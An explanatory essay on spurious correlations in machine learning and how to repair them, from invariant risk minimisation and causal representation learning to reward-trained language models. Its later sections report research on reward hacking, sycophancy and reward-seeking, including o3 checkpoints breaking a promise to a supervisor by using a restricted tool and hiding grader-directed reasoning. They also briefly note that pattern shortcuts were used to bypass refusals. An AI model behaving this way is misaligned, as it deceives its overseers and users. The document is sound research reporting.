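The method works only because the colour matched the label at different rates in the two environments, 80% and 90%. If the rate had been 85% in both, the slope for the colour rule would have been 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.85) = 0 in each. The colour rule would then have satisfied the condition as well as the digit rule did, with a lower loss, so training would have favoured it at any value of λ.

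If every hospital in the training data puts the same marker on the X-rays of sick patients, nothing in the data distinguishes the marker from a sign of disease. Someone has to supply data from an environment where the marker has a different relationship to disease, or specify that the marker is irrelevant. Splitting one dataset into environments at random does not help, because each part has the same correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting it by an arbitrary variable can introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relationship.

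In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) varied the gap between environments in tests on text. With no gap, IRM reduced to ordinary training. Even a small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the spurious cue, and accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened.

### Cues that vary but still get through

IRM can fail when the training environments differ but are too few. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied data in which some features have a fixed relationship to the label and others have a relationship that changes between environments. They proved that, for linear models, the IRM optimum ignores the second kind of feature only if there are more environments than dimensions of those features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses them satisfies the IRM condition and has a lower loss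 than the invariant predictor.

Suppose, for example, that a background signal for cows averages 1.0 in one country and 0.5 in another, a lighting signal averages 0.5 and 1.0, and the signals for camels are the negatives of these. Both signals have the same independent noise. IRM would reject either signal alone because it varies between the countries. But their sum averages 1.5 in both, so the best classifier on the sum is the same in both countries and satisfies IRM's condition. In a third country where cows stand on sand in bright sun, the sum may point to a camel. Adding that country to the training data would expose the problem, but a photograph may contain hundreds of such signals.

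For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores the changing features on inputs close to the training data and uses them everywhere else. With 100 changing features and one reasonable choice of what counts as close, their formula implies that this predictor differs from the invariant one on at most about four training inputs in a million, so the penalty hardly distinguishes the two. In an environment far enough from the training data, the constructed predictor behaves like an ordinary model, and it does much worse than chance if the correlations reverse. The proof shows that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training would find it.

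The practical penalty can also miss errors that cancel out. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reduces the coloured digits to two yes-or-no inputs, digit and colour, and calculates the best predictors exactly under squared error loss. In one case, the digit is right 90% of the time, and the colour is right 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. On a scale from −1 to 1, the practical version of IRM outputs 0.96 when digit and colour agree, which is too confident in both environments, and 0.29 when they disagree, which is too cautious in both. These two errors cancel in the single slope that the penalty checks.

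When the colour is right only 10% of the time, the loss is 0.38 for practical IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the exact version of IRM. All three are still right 90% of the time, because the digit determines the answer and the colour affects only the confidence. Adding environments that differ only in colour doesn't fix this, since the errors cancel at every level of colour reliability.

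The experiments on text are more encouraging. Grunenwald and colleagues created spurious cues in three ways (a word that depends on the label, a hidden common cause, and biased selection of examples) on each of three data sets, then reversed the cue in the test data. IRM was more accurate than ordinary training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training set. They also tested real biographies, in which gender predicted profession in 99% of cases in one environment and 80% in the other. IRM raised the average accuracy after the reversal from 43% to 79% across ten pairs of professions.

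Results were weaker for film reviews with actors' names inserted as a cue. A moderate penalty barely changed overall test accuracy, which was 74.5% with the penalty and 73.9% without it. A stronger penalty made the model much less sensitive to the names but lowered accuracy to 70.4%.

In all these experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, which left little room for solutions that satisfy the penalty without being invariant. They also built the environments so that the cue would vary. They cite earlier tests with naturally occurring environments, such as genres of text, in which IRM had no consistent advantage. An engineer who tries IRM should therefore first measure how much the suspected cue varies between the available sources, and keep one source out of training to test the result.

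### Recovering the hidden causes

IRM looks for features that predict one particular label, whereas causal representation learning aims to recover the latent (unobserved) causes of the data. For a photograph, these include the animal, the background, the light and the camera's position. A mixing function turns them into pixels. A model that could undo the mixing would represent the animal and the background as separate quantities, and an engineer could then make it ignore the background.

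Observations alone do not settle what the causes are. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, call the problem provably hard and cite work by Locatello and colleagues from 2019. The difficulty already appears with two independent causes, u₁ and u₂, that each follow a standard bell curve. Define two other quantities:

v₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and v₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2

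The variables v₁ and v₂ are also independent, and each follows a standard bell curve. For any mixing function that produces images from u₁ and u₂, another can produce the same images from v₁ and v₂. Both accounts predict exactly the same collection of images, so no number of images can show which is right. The causes are therefore not identifiable, meaning that the data, under the stated assumptions, allow more than one answer to what the causes are.

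An intervention can show whether the causes are u₁ and u₂ or v₁ and v₂. If an experimenter raises u₁ by 1 and leaves u₂ alone, v₁ and v₂ both rise by 0.71. Anyone who knows that the experimenter changed only one cause can then rule out v₁ and v₂. Data from several environments can also distinguish the two pairs if the causes take different values in each environment and the mixing function stays the same.

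### An identifiability theorem

In November 2026, Duffy, Fredriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning*, proved a theorem of this kind for physical systems. It rests on four assumptions:

- Each hidden state produces exactly one observation, through a smooth function, and no two states produce the same observation.
- The causes and the mixing function are the same in every environment. The environments differ in which values of each cause they favour and how tightly they hold to them, and the weighting follows a bell curve.
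- There are two more environments than causes.
- The environments differ in enough ways. The tightness has to vary independently for each cause, and the favoured values have to vary in a way that the tightness does not explain.

Under these assumptions, any two models of this form that reproduce the data in every environment have the same causes, except for their order, units and zero points. These differences are harmless, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different units and zero points.

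The case of a single cause u shows why the theorem needs two extra environments. One of the three environments serves as a reference. For each of the other two, a network learns to tell observations in that environment from observations in the reference, and so estimates the logarithm of how many times likelier an observation is in that environment than in the reference. Because the distributions are bell curves, each logarithm is a multiple of u² plus a multiple of u plus a constant. Suppose the two logarithms are u² − u and 2u² − u, plus constants. Twice the first minus the second is −u plus a constant, which is the cause up to units and zero point. With several causes, the proof cancels the squared term of each in turn.

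The theorem assumes exact knowledge of the distributions, which in practice means unlimited data. It recovers the values of the causes but not which causes influence which others. Getting enough environments is also hard outside a laboratory, since a scene with 50 hidden causes would need 52 environments.

### The light tunnel

To test such methods, researchers need data whose true causes they know. Gamella and colleagues used a light tunnel, a long chamber with a lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters between them. Sensors measure the light at several points. Five settings determine each image: the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and the angles of the two filters. The brightness at the camera depends on the squared cosine of the angle between the filters, as a standard law of optics predicts. The researchers confirmed that a network trained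 on the correct settings could reliably read all five from new images.

They tested one method from each of three families:

- A contrastive method compares data from environments in which someone has intervened on one cause at a time.
- A multiview method compares different measurements of the same scene, such as images and sensor readings, and looks for the causes they share.
- A temporal method follows a sequence and uses a record of which cause someone changed at each step.

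The contrastive method received 60,000 images from six environments. It was scored by the mean correlation coefficient, which is the average strength of the correlation between each true cause and the one learned quantity paired with it. A perfect score is 1. The method scored 0.285 on real images and 0.891 on images that a simulator computed from the same five settings. Its estimate of how the causes influence one another contained an average of 7.6 errors on the real data and 2 on the simulated data.

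The real and simulated images looked very similar, but the simulator had no noise. The method assumes that the same settings always produce the same image, which isn't true in the tunnel because the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera adds noise. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing process.

Noise does not explain the other failures. The multiview method recovered the colours of the lamp but not the filter angles, although the angle sensors measure these angles almost directly. The temporal method's learned quantities explained only about 9% of the variation in the matching causes on real data and 12% on simulated data. Gamella and colleagues could not rule out that other network designs or more data would have helped. The tunnel tests only the assumptions about mixing, because the researchers chose how the five settings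 depended on one another.

### Results on computed physical systems

Duffy and colleagues report much better scores with a contrastive method based on their theorem. The table gives the mean correlation coefficient on test data from the base distribution, the environment without any special selection of causes.

| System | True causes | Source of the data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped spring | Stiffness, damping | Exact formula | 0.708 |
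| Ball striking a rod | Angular momentum, bounciness | Computed collisions | 0.746 |
| Ising model of a magnet, two versions | Degree of order | Random simulation | 0.985 and 0.988 |
| XY model of a magnet | Degree of order | Random simulation | 0.935 |
| Schwinger model from quantum physics | Average electric field | Exact numerical solution | 0.879 to 0.924 |

Scores for the spring and the rod were higher on the specially selected environments, at 0.895 and 0.810. In the Schwinger experiments, training used only systems of 6, 8 and 10 sites, but scores were just as good on systems of 12 and 14. This is some evidence for the original hope, because the learned quantity kept its meaning at sizes that training had not covered.

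Duffy and colleagues also proved that the number of causes can be found by counting the independent directions in which the log-likelihood ratios change with the observation. For the spring, networks with room for two, three or four causes all showed two dominant directions. Experimenters need to know the number of causes to tell how many environments to collect.

All of these data came from formulas or simulations, so the results do not show that the method would work with the noise in the light tunnel. The highest scores also came from systems with a single cause, where the method had no causes to separate from each other. On the two systems with two causes, the scores on the base distribution were well below 0.8. In each experiment, the researchers built the environments around values of the true causes or of a quantity that controls them, such as temperature. Someone who does not yet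 know the causes may be unable to do this.

### CausalVerse

Scores are lower on a benchmark of more realistic simulated scenes. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built *CausalVerse* to combine visual complexity with known causes. It contains generated images and videos of 24 scenes, from falling objects to robots and traffic. On three scenes with still images, a network trained on the true causes scored 0.99 on average, while the four causal methods scored between 0.26 and 0.58. On two scenes with video, no method scored above 0.26.

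Two of these methods partly succeeded despite their low scores. They target groups of causes instead of individual ones. One had a correlation score of only 0.43, yet its learned quantities explained 97% of the variation in the true causes. But the causes remained mixed together, so the result is not enough for an engineer who wants to remove the background and keep the animal.

The still-image scenes also violated the methods' assumptions. The best of the four methods needs more than twice as many environments as there are changing causes, and the data supplied only four views. When Chen and colleagues generated a scene with enough environments, the method's score clearly improved. When they gave it wrong environment labels in another test, its predictions became far worse than guessing the average. The method may work where its assumptions hold, but someone with real photographs has no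 list of true causes to check those assumptions against.

### Whether a robust model must know the causes

Even if these methods are not ready, a model that copes with enough changes may have to learn the causes in some form. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved a version of this claim. Their agent is any system that chooses a decision to maximise a utility, which includes a classifier whose decision is a label. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy:

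regret = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy

A shift is an intervention on one or more variables in the agent's surroundings, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has taken place but cannot retrain. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables on which its utility depends, and that the best decision depends on how those variables are distributed. If the agent's regret is zero under every shift, its decisions determine the complete causal structure behind its utility, including all the probabilities, except in finely balanced special cases. If the regret is small, they determine an approximate causal model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links.

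The proof finds the shifts at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent must guess whether a lawn is wet without looking at it. With probability q someone turns on the sprinkler, and otherwise someone dries the grass completely. An agent with zero regret guesses "wet" once the probability of wet grass exceeds one half. If it switches to "wet" at q = 0.625, the probability of wet grass with the sprinkler turned on must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If someone leaves the sprinkler as it was instead of turning it on, and the agent switches at q = 0.83, that probability is about 0.6. The difference shows that turning on the sprinkler makes the grass more likely to be wet. An agent with small regret may switch slightly too early or too late, so its causal model is only approximate.

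Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under these shifts. But their theorems do not show how to train such a model. Data on how two quantities vary together generally do not determine which one causes the other. If the training data fit two causal structures that require different decisions after a shift, no training method can guarantee low regret from those data alone.

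The result also does not show that a particular model has learned the causes. It applies to agents with low regret under interventions on every relevant variable, which is a much stronger condition than good accuracy at five hospitals. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have learned some causal knowledge, but less than the full model. "Learned" here means that an observer could reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions. The theorem does not identify any part of the network that contains it.

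Even the shape rule for cows and camels fails the theorem's condition. It is right 90% of the time on any background. But if every animal stands on the wrong background and the agent has that information, the best policy is to name the animal that the background doesn't suggest, which is right 100% of the time. The shape rule's regret is then ten percentage points. A model can avoid the background shortcut without learning what causes what, and for many repairs that is enough.

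## Repairing language models trained on rewards

Explaining gravity to a child, unlike labeling a photograph of a cow, can be done well in many ways. Developers therefore train language models partly on scores for the models' answers. This training makes any behavior that raises the score more common, whether or not the developers meant to encourage it.

### How a reward changes a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then train it on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and usually apply reinforcement learning afterward. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a program that runs tests on code, or a reward model, another network that predicts which answers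 people prefer.

One common method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose a model writes ten equally good explanations of gravity, two of which mention a goblin, and the grader gives those two 1.1 points and the other eight 1.0. The average is 1.02 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the goblin answers have an advantage of 2 and the others −0.5. The advantages would be the same if the goblin answers had scored 2.0 points. A grader's slight preference can therefore have a large effect when the scores otherwise differ little. Training also reinforces the whole answer, so the goblin becomes more likely along with the explanation.

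The cue in this case is a feature of the model's own output, and it correlates with the reward instead of a label. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast such a behaviour spreads. In each batch of training, the logarithm of the weight that the model gives the behaviour grows by

κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Suppose the grader scores answers with the behaviour 0.2 standard deviations above the others. Advantages within a group average zero, so Ā is 0.2 × (1 − π). The product π × Ā is then 0.002 when the behaviour appears in 1% of answers, 0.018 at 10% and 0.05 at 50%. The behaviour therefore grows about 25 times as fast when half the answers show it as when 1% do.

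The model's developers compared predictions made before reinforcement learning with the results of 318 training runs. A behaviour's frequency after supervised fine-tuning gave some indication of its frequency in the final model, but reinforcement learning could change it dramatically. Predictions improved when the developers also accounted for how strongly the reward favoured the behaviour.

### How the creature words spread

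OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward of this kind. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this alarming at the time.

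Mentions of the creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one, "Nerdy", came with written instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. It averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instruction to be playful could have explained this without any fault in training. But creature words had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI examined the rewards. Its researchers used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

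OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit also appeared without them. It tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 4%, the share of other answers mentioning them might also quadruple, from 0.01% to 0.04%.

The words could also spread through supervised fine-tuning. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as fine-tuning examples, so a verbal tic that the reward has made common enters the training data, and the next round of training makes it more common. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

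This is good evidence that the reward was the source, though OpenAI does not report the most direct test, training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward. The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which creature words scored higher, not a measure of how much higher they scored.

### Four repairs to the creature words

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. This treated a symptom, because users could no longer select the setting that brought out the habit most, but the model's weights did not change. Based on the figures for ChatGPT as a whole, mentions would fall by about two-thirds if former Nerdy users received answers with goblins at the same rate as everyone else.

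Removing the reward that favoured creature words addressed the cause of the habit, but it could only help models that had not yet been trained with that reward. A model that has already learned a habit does not lose it when the reward is removed.

OpenAI also filtered examples with creature words out of the training data, which blocks the second route. This too acts on a source, but only for words on the list, and someone has to decide whether a word like "frog" belongs there. If the reward had encouraged a broader kind of whimsy, other expressions of it could survive the filter.

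Both training repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, so retiring the personality had evidently not removed the cause. After employees noticed the goblins while testing the model in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the text that Codex gives the model before every task. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", and describes it as a workaround.

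The instruction treats only the symptom, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it so that users can bring the creatures back. Removing the reward and filtering the data should work best, but neither repair has a published result. OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5 and gives no figures for a model trained from the start with both changes. If a later model mentioned goblins less often without the written instruction, that would support these repairs.

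### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Supervised fine-tuning can also create shortcuts directly. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes models that associate a subject area with a sentence pattern, meaning a sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb. A model trained on many geography questions in this form may answer "France" to "Where is Paris located?" because of the form and the name rather than the question's meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a model still answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?".

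To control the correlation, the researchers built a training set of 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts. The facts covered four areas (places, people, organisations and creative works), and each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. The wording was neutral, so a sentence might say only that a city has "a fundamental association with" a country. The researchers then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, and asked them to give the second half of each pair.

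They tested every model on sentences in the subject's usual pattern and in a pattern borrowed from another subject. They also replaced key words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech, and paraphrased the sentences to change the pattern but keep the meaning. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2, first with the usual pattern and then with the borrowed one.

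| Model size (weights) | Training wording | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93 → 42 | 90 → 41 | 24 → 25 | 53 → 44 |
| 7 billion | 92 → 51 | 90 → 49 | 22 → 27 | 75 → 63 |
| 13 billion | 94 → 40 | 93 → 56 | 13 → 24 | 84 → 50 |

Antonyms hardly lowered accuracy as long as the pattern stayed the same, but accuracy fell by 37 to 54 percentage points when only the pattern changed. Memorising the pairs would explain the first result but not the second. The larger models coped better with paraphrases in the usual subject, but their size did not prevent errors when the pattern was borrowed from another subject. Random words lowered accuracy sharply, so the nonsense question about Paris is not typical of these models. The models seem to use the pattern as a shortcut mainly when the sentence is fluent.

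The researchers also tested models without this training. On Sentiment140, a task of judging whether short messages are positive or negative, the accuracy of the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 fell from 85% to 48% on the synonym version when the pattern came from another subject. On E-SNLI, which asks how two sentences are logically related, its accuracy fell from 61% to 46%, while that of the much larger Llama-4-Maverick fell only from 84% to 81%. These tests are less conclusive because the researchers did not control the training data and had to infer from the models' performance which patterns went with which subject. The associations also matter for security because they can be used to bypass refusals, as Shaib and colleagues did with OLMo-2 and GPT-4o.

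One recommended repair is to rebalance the data by using more varied sentence patterns within each subject. This is better done before reinforcement learning starts because, under the growth formula, a habit that is already common spreads faster if the grader happens to reward it.

### Graders that favour length or agreement

A reward model can have shortcuts of its own. Its developers show people pairs of answers and fit the scores so that

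probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If people choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, the reward model's best-fitting score for the longer answer is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The scores accurately reflect those choices, but training a language model on them rewards longer answers.

Agreement with the user can become a shortcut in a similar way. If users state opinions on 100 yes-or-no questions and are right on 80, a model that always agrees with them also gets 80 right. A model that ignores their opinions and is right 88% of the time does better under a perfect grader. But if the grader errs on 10 of the 100 questions by rewarding the user's mistaken view, the agreeable model earns 90 rewards and the independent one about 80.

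Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy, and further training can reduce it once they can measure it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, list it among the failures that public benchmarks already cover. They asked AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce one failure at a time in a target model while largely preserving its other abilities. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor.

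The best methods brought significant reductions across ten failures. The improvement carried over to a benchmark that the agents had not used, to longer simulated conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse. These results are encouraging for failures that someone has already described and can score. However, the repair adds training on top of the old and does not change the grader that encouraged the failure. Developers who use the same grader for their next model may have to repeat the repair.

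### The reward as a cue that never varies

More varied training is the usual remedy when a model relies on a cue that holds only in some environments. A model that has seen both animals on both backgrounds cannot rely on grass to tell them apart, and a coding trick that passes one automatic test is of little use if it fails the others. But the grader's judgement determines the reward in every environment, so, like a marker that all hospitals share, it stays predictive however many environments the developers add.

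*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Meinke, who worked on the same study, distinguishes this from reward hacking, which is earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. The boat that went round in circles in a well-known racing game hacked its reward without any concept of a grader. A coding model that could fake a passed test, but refrains because it expects a grader to notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. The model behaves as its developers wanted, but its reason for doing so no longer applies when nobody is checking.

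As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, observers cannot tell a reward-seeking model from one that follows the developers' intentions. The researchers therefore intervened on what the model had learned about the grader. They took two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, they stated the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, defines the measure:

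grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users do not − share when users prefer them and the grader does not

The grader's and users' preferences need to conflict. Otherwise, a model that learned that the grader likes comprehensions might use more of them because it assumed that users like them too, or because the documents mentioned them so often. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model may recognise that a prompt stating them is a test.

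As a check, they trained three models to please a particular authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps showed that each model favoured the authority it had learned to please. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to hack its rewards. This version's average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

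### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a run that trained for capabilities, without safety training. On average over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and developers, although the strength of the trend varied. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

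The effect was large in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| What the documents stated | Early checkpoint broke the promise | Late checkpoint broke the promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
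| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks barely changed that rate, while learning that it rewarded honesty nearly stopped the checkpoint from breaking the promise. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because both mention honesty so much, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

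Someone reading only a model's written reasoning would miss part of this behaviour. In separate tests, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took the action that favoured the grader in 39% to 42%.

These measurements come from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why, but the result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning with automatic graders always makes a model noticeably more reward-seeking.

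### Why more variety may not help

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers report that reinforcement-learning experiments supported the framework, but its implications for reward-seeking in future large models are still predictions.

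An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

In a simplified calculation, suppose a trick that works in one environment starts at 1% of answers and reasoning about the grader starts at 0.01%, which puts the trick ahead by 4.6 in log-odds. Each batch that rewards a behaviour adds 0.01 to its log-odds. After 1,000 batches from one environment, both have gained 10 and the trick keeps its lead. If the 1,000 batches are split evenly across ten environments with a different trick in each, every trick gains only 1, while reasoning about the grader still gains 10 and ends up ahead by 4.4. The constant step overstates how fast the rarer behaviour would gain under the growth formula. A model may also solve its tasks honestly in all ten environments, and that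 strategy benefits from variety just as much.

Honest work and reward-seeking lead to different answers only where the grader is wrong or absent. An engineer could repair a classifier that uses backgrounds to tell cows from camels by adding photographs of cows on sand. The equivalent example for a language model would be one where the right answer differs from the one the grader rewards, but training on it would teach the model the wrong answer. If the engineer corrects the grader, the right answer is rewarded again, but then honest work and reward-seeking both lead to it.

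Training a model to choose users over graders runs into the same problem. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers expect safety training to have a similar weakness, since it may change only what a model believes graders want. Their experiments do not test this because their o3 checkpoints had no safety training, but they cite earlier work in which alignment training generalised worse when a model was more aware of its graders.

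Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy. Developers tell the model during training that the behaviour the grader rewards is acceptable there, so exploiting a flawed grader no longer means disobeying instructions. Højmark and colleagues note that models trained this way can still generalise badly. They recommend testing checkpoints for reward-seeking throughout training, because a finished model can score well on alignment tests by inferring what the tests reward.

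## Deciding that a failure cannot be designed out

A failed repair is weak evidence that a failure is permanent. Delzer and Bender could hardly improve one network by refitting its last layer, but using new counterfactual images nearly eliminated its reliance on a shortcut. Before engineers give up on design-level repair, they need a reason why no available method could work, or why one that works would be impractical.

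### Two rules that the data cannot tell apart

Suppose every cow in a new collection of 2,000 photographs stands on grass, every camel stands on sand, and every animal's shape is easy to read. A rule that classifies by shape and a rule that classifies by background would both label every training photograph correctly, as well as every test photograph from the same source. They would give different labels to a cow on sand, but the collection doesn't contain one.

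Bayes' rule shows how far the data can favour one rule over the other:

odds of shape over background after the data = odds before × (probability of the labels under the shape rule ÷ probability of the labels under the background rule)

Both rules predict every label correctly, so their loss and accuracy are equal. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds between the rules stay the same whether there are 2,000 photographs or two million. A heat map may suggest which rule a particular network has learned, but it can't show which rule is right, so someone has to supply that knowledge from outside the data.

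A single photograph of a cow on sand would change this. If 1% of labels are wrong, the label "cow" on that photograph has a probability of 99% under the shape rule and 1% under the background rule, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the shape rule by 99. That would be good evidence for a person comparing the two rules, but a large network might memorise the photograph instead.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

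*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on new data from the same source. Its simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person passes the disease on, D is the average number of days that person stays infectious, and early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. A β of 0.2 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.1, and so does a β of 0.6 with a D of 2. Both versions fit the early weeks, but about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 1.5% in the second. Data on how long patients stay infectious would help modelers choose between the two, but more early case counts would add little.

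D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They built 1,000 scores that predict the pressure inside the eye from genes. Many genetic variants often occur together in clusters, so each score could use different variants from the same clusters. The scores did about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied far more on people outside that population. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so picking the best score on the British data was little help in finding one that worked well on other people.

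They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Accuracy on the usual test was 75.9%, with a spread of about 0.1 points. Thirty copies of a larger network, pretrained on a much bigger dataset, reached 86.2% with a similar spread. The researchers also ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one kind of behaviour, such as coping with image noise. Models with nearly the same accuracy on the usual test behaved differently on these, and some had learned different shortcuts from others. Similar models also behaved differently under stress tests in medical imaging, language and health records.

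Retraining can therefore help show why a failure persists. In the original cow example, the best rule for the training data is wrong for beaches, so all retrained copies should fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. If copies with equal scores fail in different ways, the data do not determine which rule the model learns. But copies that fail in the same way don't prove that the data determine the rule, because simplicity bias can push every copy towards the same cue even when the data do not favour it.

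Neuroscientists have run into a similar problem. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading networks that seemed to predict brain activity equally well, but showed differences when researchers used them to create images meant to control the firing of neurons in monkeys.

### Cues that are useful but unreliable

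Sometimes the data do include cases where the cue and the label disagree, but using the cue still improves accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that the photograph doesn't contain, in which case the most accurate rule for those photographs has to use the ink. But a classifier that helps with the diagnosis would receive a photograph taken before anyone had marked the skin.

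Removing such a cue can also add mistakes. In the cow and camel example, replacing the background rule with the shape rule adds 50 mistakes per 1,000 photographs like the training data and prevents 400 per 1,000 photographs with random backgrounds. The two effects balance when one photograph in nine has a random background. If fewer do, the repaired model makes more mistakes overall, but the repair may still be worthwhile if the mistakes it prevents are more serious. If a mistake on a random background does ten times as much harm as one on a photograph like the training data, the balance shifts to one photograph in 81.

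Some useful cues are invisible to people. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model answer wrongly. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute these failures to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the label well but are brittle. In their main experiment, they altered each image until an existing network gave it a chosen wrong label, then used that label as the correct one in a new training set. A cow that the network now classified as a camel, for example, would be labelled a camel. Most of these labels would look wrong to a person, yet new networks trained only on these images did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

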